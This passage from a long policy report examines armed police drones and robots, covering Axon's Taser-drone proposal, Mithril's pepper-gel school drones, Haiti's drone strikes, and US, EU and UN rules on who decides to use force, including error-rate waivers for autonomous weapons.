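The Policing Project, which co-wrote the report on ION, proposes a moratorium instead, which would also stop police from using a robot to threaten someone physically. It argues that oversight of the police is too weak and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. It suggests that a task force could set safety standards, consult the communities most likely to encounter the robots, and propose changes to the law, such as removing officers' immunity when a robot injures someone through recklessness or negligence.

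Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium leaves room for new evidence. But while research eventually ends, fixing the oversight of 18,000 agencies might take decades, and a moratorium that lasted until then would be a ban in practice.

After the Dallas bombing, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, accepted that police might be justified in killing with a remote-controlled robot in some extraordinary situations, but it wants police drones to stay unarmed. It argues that drones are faster and more mobile than ground robots, so police are more likely to use them far from their operators and to use them too often. The harm in this argument comes from distance, which the ethics board's line-of-sight rule would limit directly without banning the aircraft.

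The ACLU also thinks police are more likely to overuse less-lethal weapons than lethal ones, because less seems to be at stake. Sinclair would give machines more freedom with less-lethal weapons because mistakes with them do less harm. Both may be right, since a weapon that does less harm each time can still do more harm in total if police use it more often.

Smith made Axon's case for the drone in 2022 by saying that the only workable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun. Mithril Defense, which makes the pepper-gel drones for schools, argues that most of the shooting is over before police arrive. Both arguments are strongest when someone is already killing people, which is also when a sceptic would be most willing to accept force by drone.

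### Will easy force replace gunfire or add to it?

The four positions differ mainly because their supporters disagree about how police would use a Taser drone. Police might use it in place of a gun, or on people they would otherwise have talked to.

The most optimistic estimate comes from Axon, which studied a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings and said that police could probably have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57% of them. It also estimated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40%, and that the two together might prevent up to 72%. The Markup asked Axon how it had done the analysis, but the company wouldn't share the details.

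Even on Axon's figures, the drone's own contribution is smaller than 57%. If police already had the better handheld Taser, adding drones and robots would prevent another 32% of fatal shootings (72% minus 40%), or about 320 a year out of 1,000. If "could have used a drone" doesn't include a judgement that the Taser would have worked, the number falls to about 175 to 255 a year, based on the 55% to 80% success rates reported for 12 American cities. The drone would also have to be there in time. That would still be a large number of lives, which explains why four members of the board voted for a trial.

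There is little research on whether officers swap one weapon for another. In Chicago, as the section on precision described, Tasers seem to have replaced milder force rather than guns. In a Las Vegas study that Friedman and colleagues review, by contrast, officers chose Tasers in place of stronger force. But those officers were in a training exercise and faced no danger, so they might have chosen differently on the street. A drone's operator isn't in danger either, so the exercise may be a better guide to drones than to handheld Tasers.

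Suppose a city's police shoot ten people a year, and five of them die. The police buy Taser drones, which replace the gun in four of those ten shootings, so about two fewer people die. But they also use the drones 200 times a year on people they would otherwise have used no weapon against. If one shock in 1,000 is fatal, those extra shocks cause 0.2 deaths a year. Overall, the drones save nearly two lives a year, while 200 more people receive a painful shock.

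If only deaths count, the drones are clearly worth having, because they would break even by preventing one police shooting every two and a half years. But someone who thinks police should not shock 200 people to save two could reasonably reject them, and no trial can settle that disagreement because it is about values. If the drones replaced no shootings at all, as the Chicago study suggests might happen, both sides should reject them.

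A police department could try to keep the benefit and avoid the extra force by allowing the drone to fire only where an officer at the scene could lawfully use a gun. The board's trial came close to this. Officers might then describe more situations as life-threatening, so the department would need to check for that. It could show reviewers the video and call notes from each incident, hide which weapon the police had used, and ask whether a gun would have been lawful. If reviewers often said no, the drone would be adding force.

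### Dallas, Sacramento and tear gas from the air

American police have rarely used robots or drones in this way. In July 2016, Dallas police improvised a robot bomb to kill a gunman who had already killed five officers. According to the Policing Project, American police have not killed anyone with a robot since.

That record is mildly reassuring about overuse, but the police in Dallas had to improvise their weapon, and officers who have a purpose-built one ready may behave differently. The ACLU reported soon afterwards that vendors were citing Dallas when trying to sell robots designed to kill. It is also unclear whether the killing was necessary. The robot let officers attack without approaching the gunman, but it might also have let them wait longer, or try tear gas first, as the police in Lubbock later did.

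Sacramento County sheriff's deputies used a drone with a powerful magnet attached to pull a knife out of a man's hand, Bindman reported in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*. The man had not responded to negotiators, so deputies flew the drone into the cluttered house and found him in a corner of the garage. The Sheriff's Office announced the disarming in June 2026, and officials called it a nationwide first.

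A magnet isn't meant to hurt anyone, so this was not an armed drone, but it did part of the job supporters want an armed drone to do. Deputies no longer had to approach a man with a knife, and nobody had to shoot or shock him. The scene resembles the one in Burlington, where police killed Phil Grenon in his shower, but the man in Sacramento appeared to be unconscious. Someone awake might hold on to the knife or panic when a drone flies at his hand.

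Police outside the United States have used armed drones against crowds. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border. In February 2024 police in Haryana, in northern India, did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi, some of whom flew kites to try to bring the drones down.

People controlled these drones too, but the choice of weapon mattered more than their control. An operator can choose where a gas canister lands, but not who breathes the gas. It can reach a man throwing stones, the woman trying to stop him and a reporter filming them both. This makes it very hard for even a careful operator to meet the duty to consider the particular person.

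The Gaza protests also show that forces equipped with less-lethal drones may still use bullets. Israeli forces had drones that could drop tear gas at the 2018 demonstrations, but a UN commission of inquiry found that they killed 183 people there with live ammunition. The gas may have prevented some other shootings.

### Haiti

Haiti's remotely controlled drones have by far the deadliest record, having killed more than 1,200 people by March 2026. The operation involves a private company, Vectus Global, which belongs to Erik Prince, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater. Little is publicly known about how the operation chooses its targets, or whether Haitian officials or the company's staff approve each strike.

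By Human Rights Watch's count, civilians and children made up about one death in 20. The other deaths may also have been unlawful, because under the police standards described earlier, belonging to a gang does not justify killing someone who poses no imminent threat, such as a man who is asleep or eating with his family. If the operation selects people for who they are rather than what they are doing, a person could carefully approve every strike and most of them would still be unlawful under those standards.

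In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that drones aimed at a suspected gang leader had killed at least eight children in Cité Soleil, a poor district of Haiti's capital. It isn't publicly known whether the operators saw the children and went ahead, which would be a terrible judgement, or didn't see them and so decided without knowing they were there. A rule that a person must make every decision to use force doesn't prevent either of these.

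Haiti is strong evidence that human control can coexist with a very bad policy, but it is almost no evidence about how well machines judge or whether autonomous drones would have done better or worse. A drone programmed not to strike whenever its software detected a child might have spared some of those who died, while one programmed to attack anyone carrying a gun in gang territory might have killed many more, including people protecting their neighbours. Either drone would still have been following somebody's policy about whom to attack.

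### The school trials in Florida and Georgia

The trials in American schools are much more cautious. The drones belong to Mithril Defense, a private company, so they are not strictly police drones, but they use force on people in place of police who haven't arrived yet. Florida gave $557,000 for a trial in three high schools, and Georgia gave about $550,000 for one in five. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes the system, Campus Guardian Angel, at Deltona High School near Orlando, where it was ready first.

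Deltona's drones don't protect the whole school. Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that the company put 13 boxes, with three drones in each, in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium. Put together from several accounts, an emergency would go roughly like this:

1. A panic button, an app or a camera that detects a weapon sends an alert.
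2. The alert reaches the control room in Austin. The team there includes pilots, someone who tracks the attacker, someone who watches the school's cameras, and a tactical commander, usually with experience of hostage rescue. Other staff talk to teachers and police, according to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*.
3. Three drones leave the nearest box. The pilots steer them with live video and a 3D map of the school.
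4. If the person has a gun but isn't shooting, a pilot tells him over a loudspeaker to put it down. If he refuses, the pilots can use sirens and strobe lights, spray him with pepper gel, or ram him at about 60 miles an hour.
5. If he is already shooting people, the pilots skip the warning. A company official told Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that they then go straight to ramming or pepper gel.

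Accounts differ on who decides to use force. The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that only a sworn officer of the school district could authorise it. In April 2026, DroneXL reported that Mithril's pilots reserved the right to act independently during an attack, although the chief executive, Justin Marston, said they would defer to the police in most cases. The company may have changed its policy, or the rules may differ between schools.

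In both versions a person decides whether to use force, but the protection they offer is very different. In the first, a pilot needs the agreement of an officer who answers to the public. In the second, a company employee in another state can decide alone to ram a teenager. Some of the pilots are drone racers, and some are as young as 18. Racing prepares them well to fly through a corridor at 50 miles an hour, but it doesn't teach them when force is justified. The tactical commander may make that judgement if the pilot has time to ask.

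The comparison with Axon's ethics board is striking, because the board rejected a trial with tighter human control than the one Mithril describes.

| What the ethics board required | What Mithril's system offers |
|---|---|
| A person decides on each use of force | Yes |
| A supervisor confirms before the weapon works | Accounts differ |
| The operator is at the scene | No, pilots are in Texas |
| Lawmakers approve first | Legislatures in Florida and Georgia paid for the trials |
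| The operator tries to calm the situation first, unless the threat is imminent | Yes, by the company's account |

Some of the differences are reasonable. The board was thinking of a standoff with an armed person, where police can wait for a supervisor. In a shooting, people could die during that wait, and an operator who had to be at the scene would arrive too late. That reasoning supports looser rules only while someone is shooting. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, 2026) that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. The next step could easily be a fight in which someone might have a knife. Jay Stanley of the ACLU predicts this, arguing that police overuse force when it is remote and carries no risk for them.

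Distance also creates a technical problem. DroneXL (2026) points out that the link between Texas and the school could lag, drop or be jammed at the worst moment. A drone that depends on its pilot would then be useless, while an autonomous one could carry on. That will tempt companies to give the drones more independence. But a trial in which people make all the decisions cannot show whether a drone would target the right person after the link failed.

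### What the school trials have tested so far

Nobody has used Mithril's drones in a real shooting. Mithril had demonstrated them 25 times by March 2026, about half of those times at schools in Texas, according to Hartman's *Photos* (2026). In drills with police officers at one Texas high school, the drones looked for a mock attacker, carried medical supplies to actors playing the injured, and flew into a punching dummy hard enough to knock it over. In Deltona in May, three drones with lights and strobes circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

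These demonstrations are decent evidence that the drones can arrive quickly and hit a target, but a dummy doesn't run, hide among other students or shoot back. The EFF asks what happens if an attacker fires at a small moving drone while students are fleeing behind it. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the attacker, especially if a teacher raised a false alarm. Mithril acknowledges that its drones could accidentally injure students.

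The drones also face practical obstacles. Blad (2026) explains in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that they can't fly through closed doors, though they can break some windows. In Uvalde the gunman was behind a classroom door. Michael Dorn, another security consultant, told her that several teachers often press their alarms at once, which makes it hard to locate an attacker before he moves. Marston replies that his team can talk to the teachers directly.

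The trials are unlikely to show whether the drones stop shootings. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 up to 21 May, a rate of about 34 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. If all were equally at risk, the chance of a shooting at any of nine schools in a year would be about 1 in 300. High schools are probably at higher risk, but even at five times the average, the chance would be only about 1 in 65.

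A year without a shooting would therefore prove nothing about the drones. The trials could still provide useful evidence about false alarms, which are likely to be far more common than attacks. For each alert, an independent observer could record whether there was a weapon, whom the pilots identified as the threat, how long they took, and whether they wanted to use force. Staged alerts with actors, some playing armed plain-clothes officers, would test the same judgement when there are no real alerts.

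Florida's plan is less informative. The state will count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. None of these measures would show that a pilot was about to spray the wrong student. By July 2026, before the first school year with the drones had begun and any results were in, the state had approved another $564,000 for the next one.

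## What do laws, police policies and companies require?

Most rules on armed police drones control what a drone may carry. Few specify who must decide to use force, and no US federal law requires a person to approve each use of force by a police drone. The clearest proposal to limit a machine's mistakes is for the military.

Rules about the weapon, the decision and the error rate would treat the Taser drone outside the shop differently. A rule about the weapon might ban the Taser, whether a person or a machine controls it. A rule about the decision would allow the Taser as long as a person approves the shot, even if she judges badly. A rule about the error rate would let the drone fire by itself if tests showed it made no more mistakes than trained officers.

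### The federal ban on armed drones

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone carrying a "dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorises it. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation. The act takes its definition of a dangerous weapon from a law on weapons in federal buildings. That definition covers anything that is used to cause death or serious injury, or is readily capable of causing it, except a small pocket knife.

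A gun or a bomb clearly counts as a dangerous weapon under the federal act that restricts armed drones. Tasers and pepper gel are harder to classify, because they can cause serious injury but usually don't. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the EFF, said in 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* that he didn't see how arming police drones could be legal. That is a reasonable view of the general rule, but the FAA could exempt any police department it chose. The act sets no test for granting an exemption and doesn't specify whether a person must decide when to fire.

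The act covers only aircraft, so police can arm a ground robot without asking the FAA. It may not cover drones that stay indoors either, because the FAA generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings. In that case, the act doesn't limit the pepper-gel drones in Florida's and Georgia's schools.

In May 2025 Representative Troy Nehls and ten co-sponsors introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*, also known as H.R. 3598. It would reaffirm the 2018 ban and then have the FAA create a regular route to exceptions:

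1. Within two months of the bill becoming law, the FAA would start a pilot programme on police drones with "nonlethal" weapons for use against active shooters.
2. The programme would work out how to validate the weapons and train operators, and assess how well the drones work indoors.
3. Within three months of the programme's end, the FAA would report to a House committee.
4. Within 60 days of that report, the FAA would begin writing a rule under which it could approve such drones for police use.

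Under the bill's definition, a drone must carry at least one nonlethal weapon, while cameras, speakers and strobe lights are optional. However, the National Police Association (2026), which endorsed the bill, said in a press release that the drones would contain "only nonlethal devices like cameras and sensors".

The optional extras also include "targeting sensors" and "intense sound distraction emitters". The bill therefore treats a very loud noise as an accessory, although the same noise could count as a weapon if police meant it to incapacitate someone. A weapon counts as nonlethal if its designers meant it to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries, and the definition sets no limit on how often the weapon may kill.

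The bill does not require a person to approve each shot. The drone must be "operated by law enforcement", but a police department could arguably operate a drone that chose its own targets. The same phrase would probably exclude Mithril's drones, because company employees pilot them.

The limits on when police could use the drones are stricter. The target must be killing people, or trying to, with a gun or explosives, and must be likely to remain a threat unless police use force immediately. Police could not use a drone against the man outside the shop while his arm was by his side, or against someone with a knife. "Deescalation" is an odd name for the programme, since it would apply only when it is too late to talk.

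The House sent the bill to its aviation subcommittee in May 2025, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* showed no further action by June 2026. Senators introduced their own version, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*, in April 2026.

Congress has also tried to restrict armed drones at the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers do police work at the border. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026) reports that negotiators added a clause to the department's spending bill in January 2026. They worried that the department might put missiles on the Coast Guard's new MQ-9B drones, though the Coast Guard had announced no such plan. The clause first covered money in "any other act", which would also have stopped the armed forces from buying combat drones, so the House limited it to Homeland Security's money.

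The bill then stalled in the Senate after the department's officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and Roll Call wrote that it might never pass. Even if it became law, the clause would have little effect on ordinary policing. It covers only long-range aircraft, and it bars the department from buying or arming them but has no rule on who decides to fire.

### State laws and police manuals

North Dakota and Illinois have different rules on less-lethal weapons for police drones. In 2015 North Dakota barred police from using drones armed with lethal weapons. An earlier draft would have barred all weapons, but legislators narrowed it after police lobbied them. State law therefore doesn't prohibit Tasers or pepper spray on drones, though police would still have to satisfy the FAA. In 2023 Illinois gave police more freedom to fly drones over public events but banned them from fitting drones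 with any weapon, lethal or not. Neither law deals with ground robots.

California's governor vetoed a broader ban. The bill, AB 2681, would have made it an offence to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). Police asked for an exemption, but the bill's author, Akilah Weber, refused.

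One group opposed to the bill described a gunman who has already hurt people and is now barricaded in a building. It argued, in Government Technology's *ACLU Urges California Governor to Sign Killer Drone Ban*, that officers would have to risk being shot to use a less-lethal weapon against him, when they could have sent a machine. This is a fair objection to a total ban, but if the gunman is alone and not firing, police can often wait while an unarmed robot watches him.

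Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He thought it would prevent some beneficial uses of force by robot, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms.

A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would ban robots equipped with weapons and the use of any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone. Violations could lead to criminal penalties, and injured people could sue. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat, but they would need a warrant where the constitution requires one, and the bill would require regular public reporting.

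The bill's exception for emergencies matters because emergencies are when police would want an armed drone. If the exception allows weapons, the bill's effect on police depends on who decides that a threat is imminent and who checks that decision afterwards. The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1. In June 2026 it was waiting in a Senate committee, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July.

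Proposed state laws on weaponized robots differ on whether they cover police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill aimed at civilians and a Montana bill that would have applied to everyone, including local police.

Cities can act without waiting for their state. A California law, AB 481, requires police to publish rules for using military-style equipment and lets local elected officials accept or reject them every year, according to Reason's *San Francisco Votes To Allow Killer Robots*. Under this law, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three on 29 November 2022 to let police use robots for lethal force. Police could use them this way only when someone's life was in imminent danger and no other option would do, and only a few high-ranking officers could authorise it.

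A week later, after protests, the board replaced its rule about the decision to use lethal force by robot with a ban on such force, and sent the question back to a committee. In October, Oakland's police had proposed a policy similar to the board's first one and dropped it within a week, according to the EFF (2022).

Police manuals can change with even less notice. In New Orleans, 404 Media found three versions of the drone manual:

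- **February 2024:** drones may not carry weapons of any kind.
- **21 June 2026:** drones may carry weapons with written approval from the Superintendent of Police.
- **1 July 2026:** drones may not carry weapons or hazardous materials of any kind.

The June version was on the police website at about the time the city council voted four to three to pay for more drones in the French Quarter. An activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members, and the wording disappeared on 30 June. The police say that this version was an early draft and that they will not arm their drones, but they did not explain how it got onto their website.

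The episode shows that a police department can make such a change without a public vote, though it doesn't prove that New Orleans planned to arm its drones. The draft required the Superintendent's approval only for fitting a weapon, possibly months before anyone fired it. Whoever controlled the drone could then have fired it without asking him again.

New York City police policy bars officers from arming robots. A council bill announced in April 2026 would make that ban permanent and also forbid using a robot in any way likely to injure someone. The bill would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Illinois's law, by contrast, covers drones but not other robots.

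The table lists the weapons and machines these rules cover. None of the rules requires a person to decide on each use of force, although a complete ban on weapons makes such a requirement unnecessary.

| Rule | Status | Covers less-lethal weapons? | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal aviation act (2018) | In force | Only if "dangerous" | Drones |
| North Dakota law | In force | No | Drones |
| Illinois law | In force | Yes | Drones |
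| California AB 2681 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Drones and ground robots |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed by the House only, as of June 2026 | Yes, with exceptions for police | Drones and ground robots |
| San Francisco policy | Adopted in December 2022 | No | Ground robots |
| New Orleans manual | Published in July 2026 | Yes | Drones |
| New York City bill | Announced in April 2026 | Yes | Ground robots |

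The EFF's proposed ban on bodily harm by drones and robots would close these gaps. The group also says that cities and states should not buy armed drones or robots. An earlier EFF statement applies the ban to robots "whether automated or remotely-controlled", so having a person in charge would not exempt a robot.

In November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is too strong for drones, given the federal ban and the Illinois law, but much closer to the truth for ground robots and for police policies. Guariglia told *Governing* that most police departments have no standards for how they use drones and robots.

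### Rules about who decides

San Francisco's abandoned policy is one of the few police examples of a rule about who decides to use force. Axon's promise that a person will make every such decision is another, but the company set that rule for itself. The most detailed work on such rules comes from the American military.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgement without approving each shot, by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then fires by itself. The police equivalent would be a chief who decided that a drone could fire its Taser at anyone shooting in a particular building.

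Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific in its draft of the yearly defence bill. The draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, step in or stop it, and take manual control if something fails. The system would also have to keep records of how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses.

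A system with a human on the loop could meet those requirements. The records would help investigators work out whether an operator had a real chance to prevent a mistake. Police could easily adopt the same record-keeping, though the draft applies only to the military. Congress had not agreed on the defence bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

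The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes military systems but not police ones. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits, can ignore its output and can stop it. It also mentions automation bias. The oversight requirements concern the software, so they would apply to both a drone and a ground robot.

But it is doubtful that these duties cover armed police drones. The act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing evidence and estimating whether someone will commit a crime, but it doesn't mention weapons or force. Software that judged whether the man outside the shop was about to attack someone might fall under the entry on predicting crime, but software that only kept a Taser pointed at him probably would not. Even where the duties apply, having someone who can stop the system is usually enough to meet them,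 so they don't require a person to approve every shot.

United Nations standards cover policing more directly but are less binding. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. Its 2018 General Comment 36, on the right to life, says that countries should not develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless they have established that such use complies with that right and other international law. The committee was concerned that these weapons lack human compassion and judgement. The comment does not require a person to approve each use, so a country could argue that a well-tested autonomous drone complies.

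The same comment calls for strict independent testing of less-lethal weapons such as Tasers, and says that only trained officers should use them. In 2020 the UN's human rights office published separate guidance that applies the principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution to these weapons, including when police use them from a distance. The treaty binds the countries that have joined it, but neither the comment nor the guidance is binding by itself.

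Governments also discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in November 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That convention governs armed conflict, so any agreement reached there will not directly apply to how police handle an arrest or a riot. Treaties about war can give police more freedom than soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on their own citizens.

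### A limit on the machine's mistakes

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in the US Senate. The bill would ban the military from using lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It contains a waiver that depends on the error rate.

The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for one system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. He would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver, and that the chance of "a result inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. Within five days, he would have to send Congress the details, including results from realistic tests.

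Senator Slotkin's office says the bill "ensures a human is involved when deadly autonomous weapons are fired". That describes the ban fairly well but not the waiver, which would let the military use a weapon without the level of human judgement the ban requires, as long as the weapon made no more mistakes than trained operators.

The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a police drone with a human operator wrongly uses force on 60 of every 1,000 calls, and a newer drone that fires by itself does so on 50. A rule that a person must decide would allow the first drone and ban the second. A rule based on the error rate, with the operator as the standard, would do the reverse.

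Comparing a machine with people avoids holding it to a standard of perfection that no officer meets, and the phrase "equivalent conditions" makes it harder to choose a test that favours the machine. Officers in Paul Taylor's experiment made far more mistakes when the dispatcher had misled them, so a fair test would give the machine the same dispatch report as the officers it is compared with.

But "commander intent" is a poor measure for policing. If a police chief wanted drones to shock everyone who ignored an order, a drone that did so every time would have an error rate of zero, even though many of its shocks would be unlawful. The same problem would arise in Haiti if commanders meant to kill people for belonging to a gang. A police version of the measure would have to count any unlawful force as an error, whatever the chief intended.

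Testing whether a machine is no worse than officers would also require a human error rate, which police records rarely provide. They show how often officers' shots hit and how often Tasers worked, but the test requires data on how often officers were wrong to use force, and under which conditions. If careful research found that trained officers wrongly used force in 1% of a certain kind of encounter, a machine would have to handle about 300 such encounters without a mistake to show with about 95% confidence that it was no worse. If the officers' rate were 0.1%, it would have to handle about 3,000.

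A limit on the error rate does not limit the number of errors. If officers use force 100 times a year and are wrong 10% of the time, they use it wrongfully ten times. A drone that is wrong 8% of the time would meet a limit set at the officers' rate. But if police used the drone 300 times a year because it was so easy to use, there would be 24 wrongful uses.

S. 4113 applies only to the military, and the waiver covers only lethal force. For other uses of autonomous weapons, the bill requires the military to follow the Pentagon's directive as it stood in January 2023, so the rewrite Trump ordered would not loosen that requirement. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft mostly follows a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

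### What companies have promised

In 2020 Skydio, which now supplies many American police departments, wrote that "we will not put weapons on our drones" and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. Most people would read the first promise as covering Tasers and pepper spray as well as guns. But Skydio could keep that promise while its customers fitted their own weapons.

Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, retreated from part of this in a June 2026 interview. He said the company had wrongly led people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. He added that "it's not our place to tell them what they can and can't do". He thought the people who risk their lives should decide.

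Bry was talking about the military, so the EFF goes further than he did when it concludes that Skydio will not restrict its customers in general. But police officers also risk their lives, so his reasoning would apply to them too. Skydio did not respond when 404 Media asked for comment.

Bry added that terrorists ignore a company's terms of service. That is true, but a police department is easier to control because it depends on the manufacturer for software, repairs and docking stations. A company that wanted to enforce a ban on weapons could stop supporting any department that broke it.

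In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed the largest pledge by makers of ground robots, an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The companies added that they had no objection to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. This left open whether they would object to a police robot designed from the start to carry a weapon.

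The letter also can't bind companies that didn't sign it. Mondaq notes that other American companies sell robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs. This may be one reason Boston Dynamics testified in favour of the Massachusetts bill in July 2025. A law would hold its competitors to roughly the same standard, and no later chief executive could withdraw it.

Skydio's 2020 pledge rules out weapons on its drones, while Axon's principles allow a Taser drone if a person decides when to fire. Axon already owns about 15% of Skydio, and a deal announced on 5 November 2026 would raise that to 37%, according to *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji*, a Polish report from Spider's Web. Skydio has more than 1,500 public safety customers.

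Axon would hold a 37% minority stake in Skydio, one of the country's main suppliers of police drones, as well as being its exclusive distributor. If Axon revived its Taser drone, it would already have the aircraft, the docks and the customers. The main obstacle in American law would be getting the FAA's permission, at least for drones that fly outdoors. None of this shows that the two companies plan to arm Skydio's drones.
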